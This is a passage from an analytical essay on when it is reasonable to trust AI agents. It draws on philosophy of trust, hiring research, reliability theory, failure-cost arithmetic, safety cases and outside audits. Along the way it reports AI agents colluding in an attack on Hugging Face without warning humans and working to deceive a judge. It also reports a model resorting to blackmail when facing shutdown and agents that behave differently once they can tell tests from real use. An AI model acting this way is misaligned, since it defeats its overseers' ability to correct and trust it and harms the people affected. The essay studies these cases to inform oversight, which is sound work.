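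The kind of explanation people give one another is also a poor guide to technical faults. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder because the program around the model cut off the end of a long message. The agent may explain that it thought the folder was temporary. A manager might accept this from an employee, but an engineer who accepts it from the agent won't find the fault in the program.

Human explanations also affect what people do next. In later experiments, participants who had explained a choice they never made tended to make that choice when they saw the same faces again. In another study, researchers misled people about their own political opinions, and some still held the new opinion a week later, especially those who had given reasons for it. If a manager says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, her colleagues will expect her to apply the same standard to others,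 and they will complain if she hires someone with less. A language model's explanation in one conversation normally has no effect on what it does in the next. Developers might be able to change this. Anthropic trained a model to state its principles when interrupted, and its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it.

Zerilli and colleagues are right that people don't need to fully understand a mind before they depend on it. But an employer has other reasons to trust someone they hire, and the comparison with people holds only if those reasons apply to agents too.

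### Likeness and a long record

People predict strangers partly by imagining themselves in their place. A shopkeeper knows that a customer she has never met dislikes being shouted at and would probably be ashamed to be caught stealing. This method works better on language models than on most machines because they learn from human writing. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, could follow much of the agents' reasoning. But a model resembles people because it was trained on their words, and it lacks the bodies, needs and upbringing that people share. A model that writes about shame as a person does may still do things that a person would be too ashamed to do. This reason for trusting people therefore applies only partly to AI agents, and it can mislead. *How Can We Trust a Robot?* (Kuipers, 2018) cites research in which people followed a robot's bad advice in an emergency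 even when they had evidence that it was malfunctioning.

A long record of good behaviour is a more promising reason for trust. A colleague of ten years has had bad weeks, made embarrassing mistakes and had chances to steal unnoticed. If she has behaved well throughout, her colleagues know something about how she handles temptation. An agent's record of ordinary work grows much faster than hers, especially if a company runs many copies. Kuipers points out that when self-driving cars share the same ethical knowledge, each car's behaviour is evidence about all the others, so people could quickly learn how far to trust them.

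But a record of easy tasks is weak evidence of how an agent will handle serious temptations, and companies often replace a model before it has faced many. They could build a more useful record by keeping each version in service for longer and increasing its responsibilities gradually, as employers do with new staff. That would mean holding back newer, more capable models that customers would pay for.

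### Interests and punishment

The political theorist Russell Hardin explained much of the trust between people in terms of their interests. In a passage from his 2002 book *Trust and Trustworthiness*, quoted by InterPARES Trust, he says that I trust you because I think you value our continuing relationship and so have your own reasons to take my interests seriously. He called this encapsulated interest. For example, a plumber who hopes for more work from a customer has a reason to do a good job even on pipes the customer will never see.

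Kuipers uses the prisoner's dilemma to show what can happen without such a relationship. The police hold two partners in crime separately. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves four years. If both testify, each serves three. Each does better by testifying, whatever the other does, so if both think only of themselves, each serves three years instead of one.

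Now suppose that after each round there is a probability δ that they will face the same choice again. Each stays silent until the other testifies, and from then on always testifies. A prisoner who always stays silent expects to serve 1/(1 − δ) years in total. One who testifies now goes free this time but serves three years in every later round. Staying silent is at least as good when

$$\frac{1}{1-\delta}\le\frac{3\delta}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad \delta\ge\frac13$$

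Even two selfish prisoners can count on each other if they have at least a one in three chance of meeting again. Kuipers warns that such models are too simple for real decisions, but this one shows that Hardin's account requires the other party to expect to be there next time and to care what happens then. A company can start an agent for one task and delete it an hour later. Even if the agent has lasting memory, nobody knows whether it cares about its future as the calculation assumes. The company that makes the agent fits Hardin's account much better, because it wants its customers to come back. But its interest in pleasing them is weaker when they are unlikely to notice a fault or when the harm falls on someone else.

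*Trust, Distrust, and Power*, a chapter in a book that Hardin edited, reports the philosopher Lawrence Becker's objection that this sort of confidence is not trust, because in the end it is the same as knowledge or power. The chapter argues that Becker oversimplifies. Someone who knew what an agent would do and had the power to stop it might not care whether this counts as trust. A bigger problem for Hardin is the stranger who returns a lost wallet, with the cash still in it, to someone she will never meet again. Her character explains this much better than her interests do.

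Punishment gives people a further reason to behave well. Hardin (2004) notes that a small, close society punishes members who take advantage of the others, so people have both moral and self-interested reasons to cooperate. Kuipers says that only a robot's designers, manufacturers and owners currently care about losing the right to operate, but he thinks this is enough to hold robots to the same standard.

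At least one company has been punished quickly after its self-driving car harmed someone. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an accident in San Francisco in which a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian under a self-driving car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car dragged the victim several yards, and Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, though Bloomfield and Rushby think the company's poor initial response probably made the punishment harsher. A company and its competitors can learn from this. But fines and lost licences deter a company only if someone can trace the harm to it, and a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth.

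There is much less reason to think that punishing the agent itself would work. OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the July attack, but nobody has shown that the prospect of shutdown made any of its agents behave better. An agent that feared shutdown might be more dangerous, because it would have a reason to hide its mistakes. In Anthropic's test, the planned shutdown gave the model something to gain from blackmail. Sanctions can support trust in an agent's makers, but for now they do little to support trust in the agent.

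### Goodwill and betrayal

Nobody can personally guard everything they care about. In her 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier gives the examples of her stamp collection, which she can't always watch, and her rubber tree, which she can't take on her travels. She has to leave them with other people, presumably ones she trusts.

Baier thought trusting people involved more than relying on them. Her best-known example is the philosopher Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If Kant had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed their trust, because he had never taken on the job of telling them the time. In her later lectures, published as *Trust*, she says that trust includes a belief, usually unspoken, in the other person's goodwill and competence. People notice the feeling of trust mainly when they lose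 it, for example when they walk from a safe neighbourhood into a tense one.

She also proposed a test for a good trusting relationship. Roughly, it should survive each side learning what the other is relying on. A relationship fails this test if a man trusts his wife only because he thinks she is too frightened to leave, or if she behaves well only because she thinks he is watching. Developers are in a similar position to the husband if they are confident in an agent only because it can't tell tests from real use. Once the agent can tell, they lose their grounds for confidence.

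Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine in this sense. Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, sets out the doubts in detail before replying to them. A person whose computer loses an important document may be disappointed, but it would be strange to feel betrayed. Trust also seems to require goodwill from the trusted party, and only something with a will can have goodwill. On this view, someone who says they trust an AI system can only be trusting its makers or users.

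Chen replies that people now build their plans around AI systems and are becoming more vulnerable to them, so it is less plausible to call this mere reliance. He accepts that vulnerability isn't enough, since people are also vulnerable to tornadoes and don't resent them. He therefore adds that AI systems, unlike tornadoes, have a purpose that comes from their designers. A chess program, for example, aims to win because its designers built it to win.

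This reply is weaker than it first seems, because if the purpose is borrowed from the designers, so is the commitment, and a user whom the program lets down should complain to them. Recent agents make a better case for purposes that don't come straight from a designer. Hundreds of agents worked for days on deceiving a judge that didn't exist, though nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. Observers may well say that these agents had aims of their own. Goodwill requires aims, but these aims were a reason to distrust the agents.

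For someone deciding what work to give an agent, goodwill matters because of the behavior it produces. A friend looking after someone's rubber tree will move it if a pipe bursts, even though nobody told her to. A model trained to protect its users' interests might take similar initiative without feeling any friendship, so people may be able to build agents that act as if they had goodwill. But an agent would have to act this way even in unusual situations where it could benefit from behaving badly, and those situations are hard to test.

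### A thousand copies of one witness

People tend to fail in different ways, so having many employees protects a company in a way that having many copies of one model doesn't. If five people check an invoice, a new kind of forgery that fools one of them may not fool the rest. But a forgery that exploits a gap in a model's training will probably fool all five copies of that model, leaving the company nearly as exposed as it would be with one checker. This is an extreme case of the shared failures that Knight and Leveson found among separately written programs.

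Statisticians measure this with the correlation ρ between two judgments, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. If every pair among *n* judgments has the same correlation, their average is as informative as the average of this many independent ones:

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.1 between judgments, a thousand are worth about ten independent ones, and so are a million. With a correlation of 0.5, no number of judgments is worth more than two independent ones. Copies of a model sometimes disagree because they choose words partly at random and may have different instructions, but they share their weights and usually the gaps in their training.

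This doesn't conflict with what Kuipers says about cars. A thousand copies working in a thousand offices provide good evidence of how often their model fails in such offices. But their agreement is like repeated testimony from one witness, so a thousand copies agreeing that a plan is safe provide hardly more assurance than a few. Copies are also easier to correct, since a company can fix them all by correcting the model, whereas a police force has to retrain its officers one at a time.

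Differences between people also make large conspiracies hard to organise, since each new recruit may refuse or tell someone. In the attack on Hugging Face, nearly all the agents on the message board joined in, and none seems to have tried to warn a human. If several hundred employees were invited to join a burglary, at least a few would probably call the police. Developers could introduce some of this variety by using models from different makers.

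Correlated failure may partly justify another apparent double standard, the demand that driverless cars be much safer than human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, then chief executive of Volkswagen, who said that Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year and that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Although 320 deaths would be a tenfold reduction, a single fault can be present in every car of a fleet at once, whereas one driver's drunkenness doesn't impair other drivers. This is a good reason to want a margin of safety and to release new software to a few cars at a time. It is a much weaker reason to wait for cars that are a thousand times safer, because people would keep dying in ordinary accidents in the meantime.

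### Slow people and fast agents

People are also easier to trust because they can only do so much. A dishonest clerk has to sleep, can be in only one building at a time and can read perhaps a few hundred pages a day, so colleagues have time to notice something odd. By contrast, the attack on Hugging Face drew in most of the agents on the message board within about a day.

Engineers can build limits like these into an agent's surroundings more easily than they can build goodwill into the agent. They can cap how much money it spends, how many files it opens in an hour and how many copies of it run at once, and they can require a pause before any irreversible step. These limits slow agents down, and companies buy agents largely for their speed. But an agent that reads a thousand files an hour is still very useful, and the company would have time to react if it began reading the wrong ones.

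### How people vet one another

Employers use examinations, interviews, references and probation, and governments add security clearance for sensitive posts. None of these methods predicts conduct very well. In a 2022 review of research on hiring, the psychologist Paul Sackett and his colleagues estimated the correlation between scores in a structured interview, where every applicant answers the same planned questions, and later job performance at 0.42. This was the highest of the methods they compared, and an ordinary unplanned interview managed only 0.19. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the chance that the higher scorer of two applicants turns out to be the better worker is

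$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

where *r* is the correlation. This comes to about 64% for the structured interview and 56% for the unplanned one, and tossing a coin gives 50%.

Betrayal is also harder to predict than performance at work because it is much rarer. In 2003 the US National Research Council examined the polygraph, or lie detector, which some American agencies use to screen staff. It imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and made generous assumptions about the test's accuracy. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail nearly 1,600 loyal employees, and one strict enough to fail only about 40 loyal employees would miss eight of the spies.

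Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while selling secrets to Moscow. His spying led to the deaths of at least ten CIA sources. He also bought a $540,000 house without a mortgage, which was hard to explain on his salary, but nobody followed this up properly for years. Colleagues eventually connected him to the leaks, partly by comparing the dates of his bank deposits with the dates of his lunches with a Soviet diplomat, but the FBI did not arrest him until 1994, almost nine years after he began spying.

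If vetting is this weak and most employees are still honest enough, their honesty must depend heavily on other things, including conscience, supervision, limited access and the prospect of being caught. Trust between people therefore doesn't rest on tests alone. An agent that does as well as an applicant on tests has matched the part of the process that gives an employer the least evidence of loyalty.

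Each form of vetting has some counterpart for agents. Examinations carry over best, since agents can take far more of them than people can. Probation carries over less well if an agent can tell when it is on trial. Nobody can supply a reference for a new model, but people can judge its maker by earlier models. A clearance investigation looks into a person's debts, contacts and past, and the closest equivalent for a model would be an inquiry into the data and rewards that shaped it. Companies could allow this, but OpenAI excluded its model's training from the investigation in July.

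Most people can't judge such an inquiry for themselves, so they need institutions to vouch for the result. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, separates three things that people tend to lump together as "trust". A system is trustworthy if it dependably does what it should, avoids harm, and works with people in a way that lets them use it correctly. It is trusted if people are willing to depend on it. It is assured if the responsible authorities have good enough evidence of its trustworthiness to approve a particular use. A system can have any of these qualities without the others. When American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 Max to service after two crashes, it told the public that the first flight would carry the airline's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Tate notes that this was irrelevant to regulators but may well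 have reassured passengers.

The same aircraft shows how an institution that vouches for others can fail. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that American aviation regulators rely on designated engineers who work inside the industry, because only people close to a product know enough to foresee its hazards. The scandal over MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the crashes, showed how vulnerable this arrangement is to the companies it oversees. Bloomfield and Rushby say regulators have since strengthened it and that it has otherwise worked well. AI developers also know far more about their models than outsiders do, so a similar arrangement could be built for AI, but the engineers would need the same protection from employers who want a favourable answer.

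### Trust through norms and reputation

Kuipers suggests that machines can earn trust without a conscience. He starts from the benefits of cooperation. When everyone drives on the same side of the road, people travel faster and crash less, and when people expect strangers not to rob them, they can spend less on locks and guards. Societies teach and enforce norms because norms make people trustworthy enough to cooperate. A robot that dependably follows the norms could therefore take part in society even if it can't take moral responsibility.

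Kuipers thinks a self-driving car should earn trust first through ordinary courtesy, such as signalling and taking turns, and then through how it handles near misses. When a ball rolls into the road between parked cars, for example, a good driver brakes because a child may be chasing it. People can learn from such situations because they are both common and demanding. Kuipers thinks they matter more than the dilemma people usually raise, in which a car must choose between killing a pedestrian and killing its passengers.

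The same approach could work for software agents. Someone could watch how an agent behaves when it comes across a password it doesn't need, or when a colleague's instruction conflicts with a rule. Its behavior in these situations is better evidence of trustworthiness than many routine tasks done well. But road users have had a century to settle their norms, and there is still no settled norm for what an agent should do with a message from another company's agent. Kuipers also admits that the boundary between right and wrong actions is far too intricate for simple rules to capture, so he wants robots to learn from many particular cases. People would then be unsure what a robot has learned about a case it hasn't met.

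Bloomfield and Rushby consider reputation as another basis for trust. Buyers rate sellers on eBay, passengers rate Uber drivers, and an AI system could likewise be programmed to value its reputation and adjust its behaviour to protect it. People would need a way to tell which system produced a given text or image, and perhaps something like a credit agency to prevent groups from rewarding harmful behaviour. The proposal is weakest where people can't see what a system does, as is Hall's hope that far-sighted systems will be honest. It also gives the system a reason to hide whatever would damage its reputation.

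They don't think that a reputation or a set of built-in ethical rules can give strong assurance for a general-purpose system. To apply a rule against helping with plagiarism, for example, a program has to determine whether the person asking for a rewrite is a cheating student or someone writing in a second language. For more capable general systems, they think restrictions on the mechanism won't be enough, and protection will have to draw on an understanding of language, intelligence and how groups cooperate. In 2024 they proposed this as a research topic, without saying what the safeguards would look like.

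Cooperation would need to include the people an agent's work affects. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often cooperated well with one another, which made the attack more effective.

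## When is it reasonable to rely on what nobody understands?

People relied on things nobody understood long before AI agents existed, sometimes with good reason. Doctors often learn that a drug works years before anyone learns how. In *Building Trustworthy AI*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng points out that people take such drugs because the drugs have passed randomised trials and won regulators' approval. He suggests that rigorous testing could earn opaque algorithms the same trust. Whether testing could do this depends on what made the drug trials convincing.

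### A drug and a wing

When Britain's Medical Research Council tested streptomycin against tuberculosis of the lungs in 1947, nobody knew how the drug harmed the bacteria. Researchers didn't trace its action to the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, until the 1960s. The trial randomly assigned 107 patients to streptomycin with bed rest or to bed rest alone, and the specialists who judged the X-rays didn't know which treatment each patient had received. Within six months, 4 of the 55 patients on the drug had died, compared with 14 of the other 52. A gap that large would arise by chance in fewer than one trial in a hundred.

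The doctors needed to show only that streptomycin was better than bed rest, under which more than a quarter of patients died within six months. They didn't need to show that it was safe, and it damaged many patients' sense of balance. But the trial showed little about what would happen later. Although the drug stayed the same, the bacteria in many patients became resistant to it, and after five years 32 of the 55 patients given streptomycin had died, against 35 of the 52 given only bed rest. Doctors recovered much of the benefit by adding a second drug, since bacteria rarely become resistant to both at once.

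Aircraft regulators require a manufacturer to submit drawings, calculations, and details of its materials and manufacturing methods along with its test results. A wing must withstand 1.5 times the greatest load that engineers expect in service. In February 2006 Airbus bent the wings of an A380 until one broke, at about 1.45 times that load. The company strengthened the design, and regulators accepted calculations instead of asking it to break another aircraft. This was reasonable because the engineers knew where and why the wing had failed, and had compared their model of the wing with thousands of measurements. When a language model fails a test and its developers retrain it, they have no comparable calculation to show that they have removed the cause.

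An agent's developers therefore can't offer the regulators' kind of evidence, and their trials are also weaker than the doctors'. Every dose of streptomycin contains the same molecule, whereas an agent may vary from one use to the next and may be able to tell when it is being tested.

### Depending on people who know

Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer without having examined the evidence. The philosopher Hardwig defended beliefs of this kind in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). A patient may be unable to do the research behind his doctor's conclusion, judge its quality or even follow it. Hardwig argued that believing her conclusion is still rational if the patient has good reason to think she has made the necessary inquiry. People who insisted on checking everything themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, because there is far more to know than one person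 can learn. As an example, Hardwig said that he believed in relativity but couldn't read the books that support it.

But he also saw that the patient's reasons are about the doctor and add nothing to the case for the diagnosis. The patient can ask a second doctor about the first, and a third about the second, but the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence.

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, reconstructs the usual view that a scientist may rely on an instrument she doesn't understand as long as someone trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it. A biologist's microscope meets this condition, but many trained models don't, because nobody fully understands how they reach their results. A model can't fill that role itself, because it can't be held responsible for what it does. Koskinen considers treating a scientist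 and a model as a single extended agent, with the scientist taking responsibility for the part she doesn't understand. She finds this hard to reconcile with how trust works among scientists.

Her objection is right about the agent's answers, but the chain can still end in evidence for a narrower claim about how often the agent is wrong. Suppose an agent reports that a contract contains no unusual clauses. Perhaps nobody has evidence for that report, but testers may have given the agent 500 contracts that lawyers had already read and found that it missed an unusual clause in two of them. On Hardwig's terms, a user who believes the testers knows something about the agent's error rate, and that is often enough to act on. This depends on the testers being honest and on the new contract resembling the 500.

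### Depending on a reliable process

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, built a theory on this sort of evidence. They were writing about computer simulations, which run through too many steps for anyone to check them all. They argued that a scientist is justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning that it tends to give true results. The idea comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared such a process to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, which isn't the case when a bad machine makes a good cup by luck.

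To show that a simulation is reliable, engineers can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and compare its results with measurements. They can also build a different simulation and see whether the results agree. Marco Ajelli and his colleagues did this with two very different models of an influenza epidemic in Italy. The models agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though one put the share of people affected 5 to 10% higher. Durán and Formanek also count a record of earlier successes and failures as evidence of reliability, along with expert judgement, which they consider weaker because experts can be idiosyncratic.

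Agents have less of this support. Engineers have no equations to verify a language model against. Two models may agree because they learned from similar text, and a new version starts with a shorter track record than the one it replaces. Comparing results with known answers carries over best to agents. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises the more general question of whether anyone can account for a machine's reliability without considering its internal features.

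Durán and Formanek concede that the methods used to show that a process is reliable must be reliable themselves. For example, nobody should trust a simulation that starts from random numbers if the program that generates them is faulty. They say they can't answer where this chain of reliable processes ends. This open question is tolerable for simulations, because scientists have long used the same mathematics and measuring instruments on many other problems. It is a more serious problem when one recent language model judges another.

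A system can also score well for the wrong reason. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) describes a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It was right about 95% of the time. When they shuffled the labels at random and trained it again, it did no better than chance, so it had found a real difference between the two sets of pictures. Durán objects that nothing in the network was connected with what is known about crime, so its accuracy gave no reason to believe that any particular person was a criminal. The biologist Carl Bergstrom and the data scientist Jevin West suggested more simply that the people in the non-criminal photographs were more often smiling slightly, and that the network had learned to detect this.

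The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose account of opacity Durán and Formanek set out to answer, makes a different objection. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) presents it through the example of a program that identifies suspects from pictures of their faces. The program is almost always right, but one day it places an innocent person at the scene of a crime. That error hardly changes its success rate, yet Humphreys thinks it may be grounds for no longer calling the program reliable.

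Durán's example of such an error is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its guidance software had earned its good record on Ariane 4, which had a lower horizontal speed. About 37 seconds after launch, the software converted Ariane 5's horizontal speed to a 16-bit whole number, which can't be larger than 32,767. The speed was too large to fit, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself.

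Durán defends the theory by asking why the error happened. If an algorithm repeats a serious mistake when people run it again under similar conditions, the fault is probably systematic, and they should find out what evidence of its reliability was missing or misleading. If the mistake doesn't recur, they may put it down to bad luck and keep their opinion of the algorithm. This is sensible advice after an accident, but it doesn't help anyone decide beforehand whether to launch. An error rate alone can't settle that, because the same rate may be trivial in a program that sorts photographs and intolerable in one used to send people to prison.

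### What a failure costs

A simple rule brings the cost in. Suppose an agent has passed *n* trials that resemble real use, without a failure. By the rule of three, its users can be 95% confident that the probability of failure in one use, *p*, is below 3/*n*. If a failure costs *L*, the average loss per use is *pL*, which is then below 3*L*/*n*. If each use brings a benefit *B*, relying on the agent pays when the benefit is larger than that loss:

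$$pL<\frac{3L}{n}<B\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n>\frac{3L}{B}$$

A company might use an agent to adjust the settings of a factory machine. Each adjustment saves $100 of an engineer's work, but a bad one would wreck the machine and cost $10 million. The company would need 3 × 10,000,000 ÷ 100, or 300,000, trials without a bad setting. If each trial takes an hour, a thousand copies of the agent can finish in under two weeks, but only in a simulated factory. The simulation's accuracy then matters more than the number of trials.

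*B* is the benefit compared with the best alternative, as it was with streptomycin. If an ordinary program could save $90 of the engineer's work without risk, the agent adds only $10, and the company needs three million trials.

The rule is deliberately cautious. Someone who used a best guess of the failure rate after a clean record, about 1/*n*, would ask for 100,000 trials. The other 200,000 pay for 95% confidence. A company can save far more by making failures cheaper. Suppose it adds a mechanical stop that prevents the agent from choosing a setting outside a safe range:

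| Cost of the worst remaining failure | Clean trials needed when each use is worth $100 |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 300,000 |
| $100,000 | 3,000 |
| $1,000 | 30 |

A mechanical stop that limits damage to a thousand dollars is worth as much as 299,970 trials, and engineers can understand the stop completely.

### When the average misleads

The rule compares average gains and losses, so it is a good guide only for someone who can absorb a loss. Suppose the factory is the company's only asset, and the agent's true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. Each use then gains $100 and loses $100 on average, so by the rule, the agent roughly breaks even. But over 100,000 uses there is a 63% chance of at least one failure, and the first failure closes the company, so it can't make up the loss from later uses.

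For a loss that nobody can reverse, it makes more sense to limit the total risk. If people plan *N* uses and will accept a probability *r* of ever suffering the loss, they need about

$$n>\frac{3N}{r}$$

clean trials. A million uses and an acceptable risk of 1% call for 300 million trials, or 300 trials for every real use. Testing can't realistically supply that for an agent doing long jobs. A death or a published secret is also a loss of this kind, and the person who suffers it often isn't the one who received the benefit. A formula that subtracts one from the other hides this.

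The rule also breaks down when the system changes. Suppose the factory's agent has passed a billion trials, leaving almost none of the original risk. Its maker then sends out an update that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a fault that shows up in 1 of every 100 uses. On average, that adds one failure per 100,000 uses. At $10 million per failure, the update costs $100 per use, which is everything the agent earns. The billion trials don't reduce this risk, because they all tested the previous version. The company would do better to keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

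### What to arrange before relying

People can therefore do a lot to make reliance reasonable without learning how an agent works. The easiest way is usually to limit the harm its mistakes can do and make that harm reversible, although this doesn't make the agent more accurate. For example, an agent that edits documents can work on copies, and one that pays bills can schedule payments for the next day so that someone can cancel them.

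The tests must also resemble the real use in the ways that matter, which is hard because people may not know in advance what those are. In one of Durán's examples, a program that assesses patients' use of prescription drugs wrongly flagged a woman as a drug seeker because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Tests on patients without pets would have missed this, however many were run. Trying an agent on a small share of real work, with people checking all of it, will reveal such problems better than a larger set of tests by people who share the same assumptions. Ng gives the example of a program that reads X-rays, which might help radiologists for a while before anyone considers letting it replace them.

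An agent's track record applies only to the version that produced it, so users need to be able to keep that version. This is hard when the agent runs on its maker's computers, because the maker may update it without asking. A customer can require by contract that the model, its instructions and its tools stay the same until the customer agrees to a change. Security fixes are an awkward exception, since delaying them is also a risk.

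Checks are worth most when they don't share the agent's weaknesses, as the second tuberculosis drug showed. The computer scientist Ken Thompson warned in 1984 about checks that do. He described a compiler that secretly added a back door whenever it compiled the login program, and copied this behavior into any new compiler it compiled. Someone could read the source code of every program on the computer and find nothing wrong. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar danger when one agent writes the requirements, another the code and a third the tests, because later agents can treat an early mistake as settled fact.

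V and colleagues also explain why no single amount of evidence makes an agent fit to use. If a developer reads an agent's small repair to a program before accepting it, the repair only has to be correct and fit the surrounding code, and she will probably notice if it doesn't. If the agent puts the same repair into service itself, the people responsible need to know how bad a mistake could be, whether anyone would notice, and whether the agent will behave the same way next time. The point is sound, although the paper only proposes a way of sorting such cases and doesn't test it.

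Finally, somebody has to answer for the result. Koskinen is right that a person can take responsibility for a machine without understanding it, and that doing so doesn't show whether the machine is reliable. But it does give them a reason to find out. Dog owners can't know what their dogs are thinking, but if the law makes them pay for bites, they are more likely to keep their dogs on a lead. Responsibility achieves little if it falls on an employee who has to approve a thousand of an agent's actions a day, since nobody could check that many properly.

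### How reliance grows in practice

Few people calculate anything before they rely on an agent. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised their programming agents. Most wrote instructions in advance, agreed on a plan with the agent, and reviewed the result afterwards. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, partly because they gave it small jobs that it finished quickly.

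The developers took shortcuts in their reviews. Several treated the plan as a description of what the agent had done, although it only described what the agent was going to do. Many took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and one suggested that nobody would need to look at the code if people guaranteed the quality of the tests. Others skimmed the agent's summary for anything odd. Reviewing was tiring because the developers hadn't written the code, and whenever an agent fixed one thing, they had to check that it hadn't changed something else.

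The researchers call these habits necessary adaptations, and for many jobs they are. A developer who lets an agent "run wild" on a demonstration that nobody will use is limiting the harm a failure can do, which is what the rule recommends. A developer working on a large existing system read and approved every line. But the tendency to trust the agent more on unfamiliar work is worrying. One developer released a feature in Go, a language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reading lines that "looked legit". He could catch few of the agent's mistakes that way. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although both may have made the same mistake.

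Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, so their habits may not be typical. Agents have also become much more capable since the interviews. The sample is useful for showing how experienced people reason about agents, but not for estimating how many reason this way.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks for approval before it acts. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users let it act without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started intervening when something looked wrong. This can be a better use of their attention, as long as they are watching and the agent doesn't do anything irreversible before they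 notice. The figures don't show whether these users were right to relax. People can learn from 750 sessions only about the kinds of job that came up in them, and they tend to hand over harder jobs as their confidence grows.

AI agents also come to rely on one another. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026; not the philosopher Chen who defended trust in machines) measured this with a game. Four agents are locked in a room and need a four-part password, with each part known to one agent. In every round, an agent can pay a coin to check one part, announce the whole password, or pass. A correct announcement frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the agent that made it. If nobody announces a password, a randomly chosen agent dies. Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and Chen scripted the fourth to be right or wrong on a schedule.

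Chen compared models that could remember earlier games with versions that couldn't. When the fourth agent was always right, four of the six models learned to check 60 to 85% less. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, going from 6.2 to 5.7. After the fourth agent made mistakes, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed more of their checks at it, while the two Claude models checked everyone. Two mistakes in a row also made the Claude models suspicious for longer than two far apart. Adding up the evidence would not produce that difference, since the number of mistakes was the same and the later of the separated mistakes was more recent.

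The models that relaxed did well in the game, while the one that never relaxed lost in every scenario in which the fourth agent made mistakes. Almost all its deaths came from indecision. But the game's rules penalize delay, and Chen ran only five sequences of games for each model with the reliable partner. Outside the game, relying on a partner so quickly could be dangerous. At the 95% confidence level, a partner that has been right ten times in a row could still be wrong in about a quarter of cases. A malicious or compromised agent could also behave well until the others stopped checking.

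### Safety cases

Some industries require companies to make a safety case before they use a system. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim, such as "this agent can't spend more than $10,000 in a day". It then divides the claim into smaller ones, for instance that every payment passes through a separate program, that the program enforces the limit, and that the agent can't change the program. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as a proof, a test or a design document. Critics can then challenge a particular step, which they can't do when a company says only that it takes safety seriously.

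Britain required safety cases for oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case is only as good as the work put into it. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer and military operators had recently completed a safety case that should have identified the danger of fuel leaking near a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They relied on its good record in place of the examination that the case was meant to document.

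OpenAI wrote in September 2026 about making safety cases before training runs. The timing is sensible, since the agent that reached a public chatbot that month did so during a training run. But people writing a case before training have to predict the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. They can rely more safely on its surroundings, such as the network and the monitoring, than on its character. And if OpenAI writes the case, holds the evidence and decides whether it is good enough, outsiders have to trust OpenAI at every step.

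Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have, says that Anthropic aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. That is better than granting the autonomy all at once. However, the document doesn't say how much evidence justifies how much autonomy, and Anthropic, which profits when customers give Claude more to do, decides when the evidence is sufficient. A published threshold, such as a number of clean trials of an unchanged version for each kind of action, would let outsiders see whether the company had kept to it.

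### Outside auditors

Outside auditors might make some of these judgements instead of the companies. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court, so a company that ignores its auditor risks little more than embarrassment. Illinois law also provides for outside auditors, and companies can't withdraw from it as they can from the accord.

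In either case, a lot depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor may look at, and who reads the report. The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is the best guide so far. OpenAI set the investigation's limits, but the investigators could trace messages themselves, which is how they learned how much their first transcripts had left out. An auditor who sees only prepared documents can't discover such omissions.

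Financial auditors have much the same problem, since the company they examine pays them. Accounting has partly dealt with it through professional standards, legal liability and inspectors who audit the auditors. AI auditors have few agreed standards to apply, whereas accountants can at least define what it means for the figures to add up.

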